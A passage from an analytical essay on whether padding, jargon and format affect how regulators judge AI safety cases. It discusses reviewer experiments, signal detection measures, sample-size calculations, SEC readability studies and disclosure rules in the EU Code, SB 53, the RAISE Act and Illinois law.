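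Padding also lengthens a document and may push the table several pages away from the description of customers. A difference between the groups could then come from the technical detail, the length, or the difficulty of finding the relevant information. A third group could read cases with non-technical padding, such as the history of the company's offices, in the same places. If those reviewers did as badly as the ones who read about subnetworks, length would be a likelier cause than technical detail.

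### What to record

Reviewers should accept or reject each case as it stands. If they could also send a case back with questions, as a real regulator can, many would do so, and there would be few verdicts to compare. The experimenter can ask for a verdict first and then invite questions. A reviewer who accepts the coding assistant's case but asks whether any test project contained links has noticed something that a reviewer with no questions may have missed.

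Confidence needs a separate rating because it doesn't always change with the verdict. *Speaking on the data's behalf*, a conference paper on how data presentation affects policy choices, reports that adding graphs to a text made people more willing to adopt an intervention without changing their confidence in the decision. Measuring only confidence would have missed this effect.

Reviewers should also list every defeater they find. Otherwise, someone who rejects the flawed case because it has too many acronyms gets the same credit as someone who noticed that the tests lacked symbolic links. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes a suitable scale, which earlier researchers used to score 171 AI-generated defeaters from two industrial cases. Each component of a defeater scored 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was present but generic, and 2 if it was specific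 and reasonable. "The tests may not be representative" would probably earn a 1, and "no test project contained symbolic links" a 2. Scorers should not know which documents a reviewer read, so the experimenter would first have to remove any mention of the padding from the comments.

The experiment should measure how long reviewers take, but the time they are allowed can also affect the results. Without a deadline, reviewers may find as many flaws in padded cases as in unpadded ones but take twice as long, while with a limit of one hour per case they may find fewer. A fixed total for all eight cases would be closer to a regulator's position, since reviewers would have to decide how to divide their time.

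### Leniency and confusion

Suppose reviewers reject 80% of flawed cases when the documents are plain and 60% when they are padded. Padding may make reviewers more reluctant to reject any case, or it may make them worse at telling flawed cases from sound ones. The rejection rate for sound cases shows which is more likely.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell two kinds of thing apart, has a measure for each possibility. Let H be the share of flawed cases that reviewers reject and F the share of sound cases that they reject. Then

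d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2.

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. The theory assumes that every case gives the reviewer some doubt, usually more if the case is flawed, and that the reviewer rejects a case when the doubt passes a threshold. If the doubt for each kind of case follows a bell curve of the same width, sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It is zero for reviewers who can't tell flawed cases from sound ones. The criterion (c) is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between the two centres, and a positive value means reviewers are reluctant to reject.

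Suppose reviewers given plain documents have H = 0.80 and F = 0.20. Then d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 and c is 0. The table compares these results with two possible results for padded documents. The last two columns assume that half the cases are flawed.

| Documents | H | F | d′ | c | All cases accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 50% | 80% |
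| Padded, reviewers more lenient | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 65% | 75% |
| Padded, reviewers confused | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0 | 50% | 60% |

Both padded groups accept 40% of the flawed cases, so an experiment with only flawed cases could not distinguish them. Overall acceptance is also misleading. By that measure, the presentation effect is 0.15 for the lenient group and zero for the confused group. The confused group makes far more mistakes, but the flawed cases it accepts and the sound cases it rejects cancel out in the overall rate.

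The lenient reviewers can still tell the cases apart almost as well as the plain group. If the regulator set a stricter standard that brought c back to 0, these reviewers would reject about 78% of flawed cases and 22% of sound ones, which is nearly the original result. For the confused reviewers, a stricter standard would mostly block good systems, because they would have to reject about 63% of sound cases to reject 80% of flawed ones again. They need a document that is easier to judge, or someone who can tell them which parts of it matter.

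A 2004 trial by Schroter and colleagues at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, illustrates the problem of leaving out sound documents. According to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes reform in scientific publishing, peer reviewers who had been trained found more of the major errors seeded in the test papers and were more likely to recommend rejection. They had probably become better at spotting errors, but they may also have become harsher. Every test paper contained seeded errors, so the trial can't show how they would have treated a good paper.

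The criterion measured in an experiment may not carry over to a real regulator. People are usually more reluctant to reject when they expect flaws to be rare, and far fewer than half of the cases a real agency receives might be flawed. Sensitivity (d′) depends less on this expectation, so a fall in d′ would be more worrying for a regulator than a shift in the criterion.

If nobody in a group rejects a sound case, d′ can't be calculated because z(0) is infinite. Researchers commonly handle this by adding half a rejection to the count and one case to the total before calculating the share rejected. A statistical model that estimates all the reviewers together, while allowing each one a different threshold, would be more reliable than computing d′ separately for each reviewer from only eight verdicts.

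### How many reviewers it would take

To detect a fall in H from 0.80 to 0.60, the experimenter first needs to know how many independent judgements of flawed cases each group must make. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (at the 5% level) if the fall is real. The average of the two shares is 0.70, so the number per group is

[1.96 × √(2 × 0.70 × 0.30) + 0.84 × √(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.40)]² ÷ (0.80 − 0.60)² ≈ 81.2,

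or 82 after rounding up.

Each reviewer judges four flawed cases, but these four judgements are not independent, because a strict reviewer will tend to reject all of them. The intraclass correlation measures this tendency. It is 0 if a reviewer's verdict on one case tells you nothing about the same reviewer's verdict on another, and 1 if every reviewer gives all four cases the same verdict. With a correlation of 0.3, the required number of judgements rises by a factor of

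1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9.

That makes about 156 judgements per group, or 39 reviewers judging four flawed cases each. The plain and padded groups together need 78 people.

The correlation of 0.3 is a guess that a pilot study would have to check. If it were 0.5, each group would need 52 reviewers instead of 39. With a correlation of 0.3, doubling the reading to eight flawed cases per reviewer would only reduce each group from 39 reviewers to 32.

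These figures apply only to the fall in H. If each reviewer also judged four sound cases, and the correlation were the same, the change in d′ would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.6. Confusion, which lowers d′ by 1.18 in the example, would show clearly. Leniency lowers it by only 0.15, which the experiment could not distinguish from no change or from a fall of 0.7. So 78 reviewers would be enough to detect severe confusion, but not to establish that padding leaves sensitivity intact.

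The calculation also treats the eight systems as if they were the only ones of interest. Topics made a large difference in the online study by Väth and colleagues, and safety cases may vary just as widely. Giving each reviewer a different set of eight systems from a larger pool would better show whether the effect depends on one unusual flaw.

#### Finding the people and the time

Recruiting 78 regulators looks difficult but possible, since Beyer and colleagues recruited 75. Officials outside specialist agencies may be easier to find. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort et al. worked with a national association of municipalities in Brazil and recruited 764 local officials, most of them mayors, for an experiment on how they value and learn from research. Many mayors would count as non-specialist reviewers of an AI safety case, though few have had to approve a technical system based on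 a document.

The reviewers' time may be harder to get. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that trained reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent an average of 117 minutes on a manuscript and untrained ones 109. At two hours per case, each reviewer would need 16 hours for eight cases, and the whole experiment would take about 1,250 hours. A full review of a real safety case takes far longer. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months on DeepMind's, with six people each working roughly one day a week for three months. At that rate, the experiment's 624 reviews would take 208 person-years.

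The safety cases in such an experiment would have to be a few pages long. Even the documentation study with AI developers used only parts of its documents, which were 5 to 13 pages long. Short cases can show whether irrelevant paragraphs change a reviewer's judgement, but not what happens when a reviewer runs out of time partway through a long one. An experimenter could imitate that pressure by allowing ten minutes for a five-page case, though skimming five pages may not be much like losing track of the argument in six hundred.

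The six members of the DeepMind review first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid groupthink. Reviewers in the experiment should likewise give their verdicts before they talk to one another. If an agency normally decides in committee, the experimenter can then hold a discussion and record a second, joint verdict, but each committee counts as only one independent judgement. Team members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more problems on first reading in the DeepMind review, so the experimenter should also record each reviewer's background and divide experienced reviewers evenly between the groups.

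### Field data from real regulators

Financial regulators leave a public record of how they handled thousands of documents, and some researchers have used it to study readability. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. If it finds a problem, it sends the company a comment letter, and the company has to keep replying until the SEC is satisfied. Cassell, Cunningham and Lisic (2019) summarise their study of these replies in *The Readability of Company Responses to SEC Comment Letters*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

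One study used three formulas to score the readability of companies' replies to SEC letters. One of these, the Fog index, adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words with three or more syllables, then multiplies the total by 0.4. Higher scores mean harder reading, and a reply with 20 words per sentence and 15% long words scores 14. On all three measures, less readable replies were associated with a longer wait for the SEC's next letter and with more amended filings or restated accounts.

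In the experiments on jargon, obscure wording could make a weak explanation more satisfying, but in the SEC reviews it was associated with worse outcomes for the company. The two findings are compatible because the SEC's review staff include accounting and industry specialists, who are more likely than a lay reader to notice when a difficult sentence doesn't answer their question. They can also write back and ask again.

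The SEC data make it easier to separate wording from content than most field data do, because each reply answers specific questions and the researchers could compare companies that had faced similar ones. A study of annual reports alone can't separate the two as well, because the companies weren't responding to the same questions. The researchers adjusted for the number of comments in the SEC's letter, the readability of that letter and of the original filing, and features of the company and its auditor.

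They could not adjust for what the company knew about its own accounts. Suppose 100 companies have a serious accounting problem and 400 do not. Those with a problem write an unreadable reply 60% of the time, perhaps because they have something to hide, and the others do so 30% of the time. The SEC's staff ignore the writing entirely and get a restatement from 20% of the companies with a problem and 2% of the rest. The result would be:

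| Reply | Companies | Expected restatements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable | 180 | 14.4 | 8.0% |
| Readable | 320 | 13.6 | 4.3% |

Companies with hard-to-read replies could restate their accounts almost twice as often even if readability had no effect on anyone's decision. Cassell and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and say that deliberate obfuscation or unmeasured differences between companies could explain the pattern.

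The longer wait is just as ambiguous. A confusing reply may slow the reader down, but a complicated accounting question would both produce a confusing reply and take longer to resolve. A delay can also reflect good work if the reviewer spends the extra days checking a doubtful claim.

*Corporate reporting readability and regulatory review risk* (2018) looked at an earlier stage of the process and found that companies with more readable reports were less likely to receive a comment letter from the Securities and Exchange Organization of Iran. This may be because clear reports leave the regulator with fewer questions, or because well-run companies both write clearly and give the regulator less to ask about. Companies that expect close scrutiny may write more carefully, in which case the regulator also affects the writing.

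Researchers can't calculate d′ or c from either dataset. Calculating H and F requires knowing which filings were flawed, and the record contains only the flaws that somebody found. If obscure writing helped some companies hide problems from the SEC, those companies would appear in the data as having none.

A regulator could get stronger evidence by randomly assigning different versions of safety cases to its own reviewers. For example, it could have an outside editor prepare a shorter version of every AI safety case it receives, with the same claims and evidence, and then randomly choose which version each reviewer reads first. A second reviewer would read the other version before the agency made its decision, so that no company's outcome depended on which version the first reviewer was assigned. The agency could compare the two groups' provisional verdicts, questions and hours spent. It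 still wouldn't know which real cases were flawed, so to measure reviewers' accuracy it could mix in a few test cases, some with deliberately added flaws and some sound.

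## Whether disclosure and format rules reduce the effect

A regulator worried about presentation can try to change the documents it receives or the people who read them. Rules about documents apply to every company at once and don't require the agency to recruit anyone. A rule might limit length and irrelevant material, require a plain-language summary, impose a fixed template, or compel companies to disclose counter-evidence, comparison figures and uncertainty. Recent AI laws rely mostly on disclosure. They specify in some detail what companies must report, but contain little about how readable the reports must be.

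### What the laws require of a document

The most demanding requirements are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is voluntary, and the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026.

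A company that follows the Code gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. In the report, the company must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail (defeaters, in the language of safety cases). It must also report all test results relevant to understanding the risks, its assumptions about how people will use the model, and the limitations of its safety measures.

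The same report must describe the model's architecture and training, and anything about the model that changes the wider risk landscape, such as a new architecture that greatly improves efficiency. An agency that tracks the whole field needs this information, but much of what the Code requires here is irrelevant to judging whether this particular model is safe.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers of the largest models must publish a transparency report with each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They may put these summaries in a larger document of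 any length. The report must appear "clearly and conspicuously" on the company's website, but this phrase is about where people can find the report and doesn't require it to be easy to read.

SB 53 requires clear writing in one place, the state's form for reporting a critical safety incident, which must include "a short and plain statement" of what happened. It doesn't require the same of the summaries of risk.

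New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote it, matches California's law almost word for word on transparency reports. One difference is that New York requires a company to describe its safety framework, meaning its general policy for managing risk, "in detail", which means providing more material. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says that the Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office might eventually write format rules, if its authority extends that far.

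Illinois followed with SB 315. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), says it closely follows the other two states' laws but also requires an audit by an independent third party. LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), mentions annual audits and requirements to publish their results.

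An independent audit could help a non-specialist reviewer more than any rule about wording, but its value depends on what the auditor checks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls these compliance audits, which suggests that the auditor checks whether a company did what it promised and what the law requires. Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case must also explain why following the framework makes the risk acceptable. Compliance alone doesn't show this, because a company could comply fully with a framework that never mentions symbolic links.

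The table compares what each regime requires in the report on a new model. It leaves out Illinois, whose reporting duties resemble those of the other two states.

| Kind of rule | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Length and relevance | No limit, but detail should be proportionate to risk | No limit |
| Plain language | No requirement | No requirement |
| Template | Long list of required contents | Short list of required contents |
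| Counter-evidence, comparisons, uncertainty | Specific requirements for each | Summaries of assessments and results, and a ban on misleading statements |

### Limits on length and relevance

A page limit is the most direct remedy for information capture because it leaves reviewers time to check what they have read. It also makes all companies shorten their submissions at the same time, so an honest company is not at a disadvantage if it leaves out padding.

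Under a page limit, the company decides what to cut. Suppose its 600-page case contains 400 pages of padding and one page admitting that no test project contained links. It could reach 200 pages by deleting all the padding, but it could also keep a page of padding on subnetworks and delete the admission instead. The shorter document would then be missing evidence, which is worse than being padded. The regulator could exempt known problems from the page count, so that the company at least couldn't blame the limit for leaving them out.

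A relevance rule would require companies to state which claim each passage supports. A company would have to cut a paragraph about 128 subnetworks unless it could link the paragraph to a claim. But irrelevant material is easy to link to a claim, as the premises about pilots' training in the European airspace case showed. A reviewer would still have to judge whether each link is real, and a reviewer who could do that reliably would have little need for the rule.

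The EU Code has a principle of proportionality instead of a length limit. The level of detail should match the level of risk, and smaller companies may provide less detail to suit their size and capacity. This suits specialists, who need more information about a more dangerous model, but it also means that readers who are susceptible to padding get the longest documents when a mistake would do the most harm. The Code lets a company refer to information it has already given the AI Office instead of repeating it, which should shorten documents somewhat and avoid the emphasis that repetition adds.

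### Plain language

The experiments on jargon suggest that a plain-language rule would expose companies with nothing to say and cost the others little.

However, plain words can also impress readers, as "brain scans" did in the neuroscience experiments. A company could comply by writing that "the deeper layers of the assistant's network keep it focused on the project", which uses no difficult words but doesn't explain anything.

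Regulators also need some way to decide whether a summary is plain enough. A common choice is the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

Here are its results for three statements the company might make about its coding assistant.

| Statement | Grade |
|---|---|
| The tests were clean. The tool is safe. | −2.2 |
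| No test project contained symbolic links, although a third of customers' sessions involve projects that do. | 9.8 |
| None of our tests used links. A third of users do. | −0.6 |

Under a rule that requires an eighth-grade reading level, the empty reassurance passes and the defeater fails. The company can rewrite the defeater to pass, as in the last row, but the new version is less accurate, because a third of sessions is not the same as a third of users, and an official might think that "links" means web addresses. A careful writer could do better with a few more words, but the added accuracy would not improve the score under the formula.

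### What developers wrote under a plain-language policy

*Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence on whether technical people can write for lay readers when a policy tells them to. It reports two experiments with 194 graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning. About half of the students on the course had experience in software engineering and 63% in data science, from internships, research or jobs. Each student spent about eight hours explaining an imaginary device that photographs the eye and uses a model to screen for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They wrote general documentation for the device, such as a handbook, and an explanation of an individual result.

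In the first experiment, each of 124 students received one of six versions of a policy. Three versions consisted of one sentence requiring clear, accessible documentation in plain language, and the other three added a detailed list of requirements. In each set of three, one version stated no purpose, one gave the purpose of helping people work effectively with the AI, and one gave the purpose of preserving people's dignity. The students assessed their own compliance, and their grades did not depend on it.

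The policy's length and purpose made little difference. Students tended to report the model's accuracy even when their policy didn't ask for it, and they rarely named the organisation responsible for the device, although every version required it. Nahar and colleagues conclude that the students largely wrote what they already understood and found intuitive. Many also claimed to have complied when they obviously had not.

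In the second experiment, another 70 students all received the detailed list, and this time compliance counted towards their grades. The assignment also specified that nurses or volunteers would use the handbook and that patients would receive the individual result. Compliance rose for almost every requirement, but sometimes from a very low base. Only 20% of students stated which personal data the device used, and 47.1% gave a way to report misuse or harm.

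The documents were still hard to read. The detailed policy required an eighth-grade reading level for untrained users, measured with the formula above. Across both experiments, only four explanations of an individual result passed, and no student passed on both documents. The researchers judged that 87.7% of the patient explanations in the first experiment and 85.7% in the second required expertise in machine learning. Many students showed an eye image with highlighted areas but didn't explain what the highlighting meant. One attributed a diagnosis to "image_embedding_973". Another student objected that "perfect English and documentation skills aren't typically required of software experts".

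This is better evidence about writers than about readers. No nurse or patient read the documents. The researchers decided what a patient would understand, and they knew more about the subject than the students did. They had prepared by interviewing regulators, clinicians and patients, but their judgement may still have been too harsh. The comparison between the two experiments is also imperfect, because the students took the course in different semesters and only the second group knew who their readers were. However, the second policy left out the requirement to name the responsible organisation, and compliance with that item didn't rise, which suggests that enforcement caused the rise in compliance elsewhere.

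Unlike the students, a frontier AI company can afford editors and has more than eight hours, but it also has a commercial reason to be reassuring. The students failed mainly because they didn't know what their readers needed, and a rule that only requires plain writing doesn't help engineers work that out.

The few good handbooks in the study suggest a more useful standard. They describe accuracy in terms of missed cases and false alarms, and point out where the model is weak so that a nurse knows when to challenge it. A regulator could apply a similar standard by giving a company's summary to 20 officials from other departments and asking them what the company had not tested. If most of them couldn't answer, the regulator would return the summary to the company, whatever its reading level. This test would cost more than running a readability formula, but it would reject a sentence like "The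 tool is safe."

### Fixed templates

A template stops the company from choosing the order of topics and gives it less control over emphasis. It also makes a missing argument visible. If every safety case had a box headed "Why the tests resemble real use", a company that would otherwise go straight from its test log to its conclusion would have to fill in the box or leave it blank.

Some templates for such documents already exist. Sidley's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a Model Documentation Form that comes with the transparency chapter of the EU Code. The AI evaluation organisation METR wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from the point of view of an invented developer, drawing on the Code and SB 53. A small company can use an example like this to organise its framework, but a company can also copy the sentences without doing the work they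 describe.

The student experiments offer modest support for templates. In the second, enforcing the list of requirements produced one statistically significant improvement in quality. More of the explanations, especially the handbooks, considered how people would use the device instead of describing the model in isolation. Nahar and colleagues think this happened because even students who were only ticking boxes had to give some thought to harms and how to report them. But some students complied by encouraging users to report problems without giving an address for reports.

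Much therefore depends on the question in the box. "Do the tests resemble real use?" invites the company to write "yes". A table with one column for test conditions and another for customers' conditions is harder to fill with nothing. The EU Code already contains the idea. One way it gives to show that test results apply outside the laboratory is to document how the test environment differs from the real world. For the coding assistant, the important row would be:

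| Condition | Test sessions | Customers' sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Project contains symbolic links | 0% | 33% |

An official with no technical training could see that something was wrong with this row without knowing what a symbolic link is. But the company has to think of including the row, so a template can make a gap obvious only if the company already knows about it.

Buhl and colleagues write that safety cases emerged partly because critics objected that detailed design rules did not encourage developers to assess safety comprehensively. A rigid template could bring back the same problem, because companies might treat a completed template as proof of safety. The Code reduces this risk somewhat, since following it is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the AI Act, and an official doesn't have to accept a report that is complete but unconvincing.

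### Counter-evidence, comparisons and uncertainty

Of the four kinds of rule, only compulsory disclosure deals directly with missing evidence. It can also keep accurate figures from misleading readers who have nothing to compare them with, if the law specifies the right comparison. The EU Code requires human baselines where they apply. But in the bar exam experiment, a human baseline would have made the unfair model look excellent, because the model was more accurate than the participants. Only comparing its accuracy with that of predicting a pass for everyone would have exposed the problem.

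Another of the Code's comparisons would be more useful for evaluating a company's safeguards. The company must compare the risks with its safety measures in place against the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. That would reveal a safeguard that had increased the risks, as in the earlier example.

The Code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This is valuable because the company doesn't choose what the reviewer sees. If a third of test sessions had involved links, as customers' sessions do, five random sessions would include none about 13% of the time:

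(2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.13.

Five sessions without links would therefore be only weak evidence that the tests were unrepresentative. With 20 sessions, the figure falls to about 0.03%, and a reviewer who knew how customers used the assistant could be almost certain of it. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Unlike a list of known weaknesses, random samples can reveal a problem that the company never noticed, although the reviewer still has to know what to look for.

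#### Confidence in what?

Rules on disclosing uncertainty should require developers to state a claim and the confidence in it together. Barrett and colleagues separate the strength of a claim from the confidence that the argument supports it, and note that a developer can trade one for the other. For example, after no failures in 60,000 test sessions of the coding assistant, the company can report 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 20,000, or 99.75% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000. The evidence is the same, but a summary that gives only the percentage looks better with the weaker claim. Neither percentage accounts for doubt about whether the tests resemble real use.

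#### When disclosure backfires

Disclosure adds pages, and a company can disclose too much. Suppose a company lists one serious weakness, which the averaging reader from earlier scores at 0.1, and 19 trivial ones, which she scores at 0.5. Her average is

(0.1 + 19 × 0.5) ÷ 20 = 0.48,

compared with 0.1 for the serious weakness alone. The company has hidden nothing, and may even seem unusually frank. If the law required companies to rank their known problems and put the worst first, this would be harder to do, though the company would still choose the ranking.

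Frankness could also mislead reviewers when disclosure is mandatory. A list of weaknesses that a company volunteers is some evidence of care, just as clear writing can be. Once every company has to provide a list, having one is no longer evidence of care, and a reviewer who still treats it as a good sign will trust careless companies too much. Whether real officials make this mistake is unknown, and even if they do, the content of the lists could still be worth having.

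California and New York instead ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could deter a company from publishing a favourable figure it knows is deceptive. The bans seem much less likely to cover padding, since a paragraph on subnetworks is true and contains no statement about risk. Both laws also exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably protect a company misled by its own jargon.

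### Layered submissions

Most of these rules would make documents shorter or simpler, but a specialist can't check a claim from a summary. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, for instance, had to ask the company for more information. A short document can also hide a flaw. The statement "The assistant changed no outside file in 60,000 test sessions" is true, plain and relevant, but an official who reads nothing else can't tell what the sessions left out.

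The obvious compromise is a layered submission. The first few pages would state the claim, the main steps of the argument and the most serious known defeaters. The full argument would come next, followed by the test logs and technical descriptions. A board member could stop after the first layer. Every statement in the first two layers would refer to the pages that support it, so that a specialist could trace any step to the evidence.

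The EU system already works somewhat like this. Under the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, companies publish a summarised Model Report where this is necessary to deal with the risks, and send the full report to the AI Office. They keep detailed descriptions of the architecture and evaluations until the AI Office requests them. That keeps at least some technical detail away from readers who don't need it. But the layers exist mainly to serve different audiences and protect confidential information, and the full report doesn't have to begin with a short account of the company's argument.

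A layered submission would save time. In the earlier example, a reviewer has 60 hours for a 600-page case and reads a page in six minutes. If the top layer gives the core of the argument in the first 20 pages, she can read it in two hours, spend 15 hours on another 150 pages, and have 43 hours left for rerunning tests. If the crucial flaw is on one of the other 580 pages and she chooses her 150 at random, she has a 26% chance of reaching it. Her chance is higher if the company, which writes the top layer, uses it to direct her to the weakest steps, and lower if the company directs her to the strongest.

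One remedy is to have a reviewer write the summary instead of the developer. The process that Buhl and colleagues describe already includes a reviewer between the developer and the decision-maker, who could write the summary after reading the whole case. The decision-maker would then depend on the reviewer's emphasis rather than the developer's. The full document's presentation could still sway the reviewer, but the reviewer has more time than the decision-maker and probably more expertise. If the developer insists on writing its own summary, the reviewer could add a page of objections to it.

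The best form for the top layer is also unclear. The visual summaries that Barrett and colleagues recommend could help an executive find the weakest step, but they could also make a guess look like a measurement. There is little evidence about which effect is more likely.

No published experiment appears to have compared a layered safety case with a continuous one, with regulators or any other readers. The experiment outlined earlier could add a layered condition, with some flaws visible in the top layer and others only in the evidence. Layering would presumably help reviewers find the flaws in the top layer, but they might miss more of the flaws in the evidence than if they had to read a continuous document to the end. The experimenter should therefore record which layers each reviewer opened before reaching a verdict.

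The EU Code also creates an opportunity to collect some field data. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver its full Model Report up to 15 business days late, as long as it first supplies an interim report with the justification for its decision and any changes to the risk landscape. Officials could therefore have the argument for about three weeks before they received the detailed test results. They could record a provisional verdict and their main doubts after reading the interim report, and again after reading the full one. The full report contains new evidence, so a change of verdict wouldn't count as a presentation effect. But if officials hardly ever changed their minds or raised new doubts after receiving the results, the AI Office would have reason to ask whether they were reading them closely.

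## Whether training and structured review reduce the effect

Besides setting rules about the format of safety cases, an agency can try to change how its reviewers read, either by training them beforehand or by giving them a procedure to follow with each case. The best-controlled evidence comes from lay readers who did a short task partway through judging an explanation. Evidence on the procedures that professional reviewers use comes mostly from people who designed or promote those procedures.

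### Making readers use the explanation

Cruz and Lombrozo think readers let jargon stand in for a missing step. If so, a task that requires the missing step should reveal the gap. In their Study 3A, 1,026 people each read one explanation in plain words and one with jargon. About half the participants read circular explanations and the rest read complete ones. All participants rated each explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question that required information found only in the complete version, and then rated the explanation again. For the explanation about scented candles, the question was how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate.

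The table shows average satisfaction on the seven-point scale, calculated from the coefficients in Cruz and Lombrozo's statistical models.

| Explanation | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Circular, plain | 2.86 | 3.05 |
| Circular, with jargon | 3.82 | 3.59 |
| Complete, plain | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Complete, with jargon | 4.50 | 4.29 |

Jargon made circular explanations almost a full point more satisfying before the question and just over half a point more satisfying after it. Only about half of this drop came from lower ratings for the versions with jargon, and the rest came from higher ratings for the plain versions. The question may have raised those ratings by mentioning dangerous chemicals, which the circular explanation of the candles did not mention.

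A safety reviewer also needs to tell real explanations from empty ones, and judging by the average ratings, the question did not seem to help readers do that. Among explanations with jargon, complete ones scored 0.68 points higher than circular ones before the question and 0.70 points higher after it, because both ratings fell by about the same amount. Among plain explanations, the difference shrank from 1.43 points to 1.19. Readers seem to have become stricter about jargon in general, which is closer to a shift in criterion than a gain in sensitivity. The comparison is rough because different people read the circular and complete explanations, and the study was not designed to make it.

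In Study 3B, 512 people rated four circular explanations, two of them with jargon, and then wrote their own explanation of each topic. Afterwards, their satisfaction with the original explanations fell by 0.42 points for those with jargon and rose by 0.13 for the plain ones. This reduced the advantage of jargon from about 1.1 points to 0.5. Participants also rated the gaps in the explanations with jargon as 0.54 points larger than before, and the gaps in the plain ones as about the same. In the mediation analysis, perceived gaps accounted for about two-thirds of the fall in satisfaction.

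Neither study had a group that rated the explanations twice with no task in between, so part of the change in ratings may come from being asked a second time. Study 3B used only circular explanations, so it didn't test whether writing makes people rate good ones too harshly.

Having reviewers explain a claim in their own words could help more in an agency than in these experiments, where participants had nobody to ask and could only change a rating. Suppose an official has to write down, in her own words, why the coding assistant leaves outside files alone. If all she has is "policy-conditioned action selection", she will struggle to finish the sentence, and she can then ask the company what the phrase means.

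### Misjudging one's own explanation

Participants in Study 3B also predicted how good another person would find their explanation of each topic. Before writing the explanations, they expected to do better on topics where they had read jargon. After writing them, they lowered their predictions for those topics by 0.42 points and raised those for the other topics by 0.17.

In a subsample of 374 participants, only 22.3% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any jargon. In Study 4, 421 new people rated the subsample's explanations. Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that participants who had read jargon would overestimate the quality of their own explanations, but participants in every condition underestimated it.

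An exploratory analysis measured calibration, defined here as the correlation between the writers' forecasts and other people's ratings.

| What the writer had read and written | Correlation before writing | Correlation after writing |
|---|---|---|
| Read a plain explanation | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Read jargon and used some | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Read jargon and used none | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Only the 0.06 correlation is too small to distinguish from zero. People who had read jargon but couldn't or didn't reproduce it seem to have had no idea how good their explanation would be until they tried to write it. But all of these correlations are weak. Even 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in ratings, and Cruz and Lombrozo did not correct for making several comparisons.

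The subsample also left out at least 50 people who refused to answer or said they didn't know. That makes sense in a study of explanations, but the exercise may have worked best for these people, because an official who writes "I don't know why it leaves those files alone" has found the gap in the argument.

Study 4 also shows how jargon could spread through an agency. Its participants rated explanations that had kept some jargon 0.92 points higher than explanations written after reading a plain text. Explanations that had dropped the jargon were not rated reliably higher. An official who copies "policy-conditioned action selection" into her memo may therefore impress the board that reads it, although she understands the term no better than they do. To prevent this, the agency could ask reviewers to leave out any term they can't define.

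### Whether training lasts

In Studies 3A and 3B, participants did the task and rated the same explanations again in a single session. Neither study tested participants on new explanations or at a later date, but a reviewer who takes a course has to apply it months later to a different company's safety case.

The classroom experiment by Väth and colleagues might look like a test of training, since it was part of a lecture meant to teach students to recognise empty explanations. Second- and third-year students of biology and biochemistry at the University of Göttingen each received a slip of paper with one of four explanations of the curse of knowledge. They rated it from −2 to 2, and the lecturer then showed them the results and explained the point of the exercise. Ratings from 887 students between 2008 and 2022 gave these averages:

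| Explanation | Without irrelevant neuroscience | With irrelevant neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Irrelevant neuroscience made the good explanation less satisfying and barely changed ratings of the bad one. In the original study, by contrast, students rated bad explanations higher when they contained neuroscience. But this experiment used only one of the original 18 topics, and its results varied considerably from year to year.

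The students gave their ratings before the lesson, so the averages can't show whether it worked. The lecturer could test that some weeks later by asking students to rate a different set of explanations, then comparing the ratings of students who had taken the lesson with those of students who had not.

The *BMJ* trial described earlier did test training on reviewers. But it can't show whether they became more accurate or only harsher.

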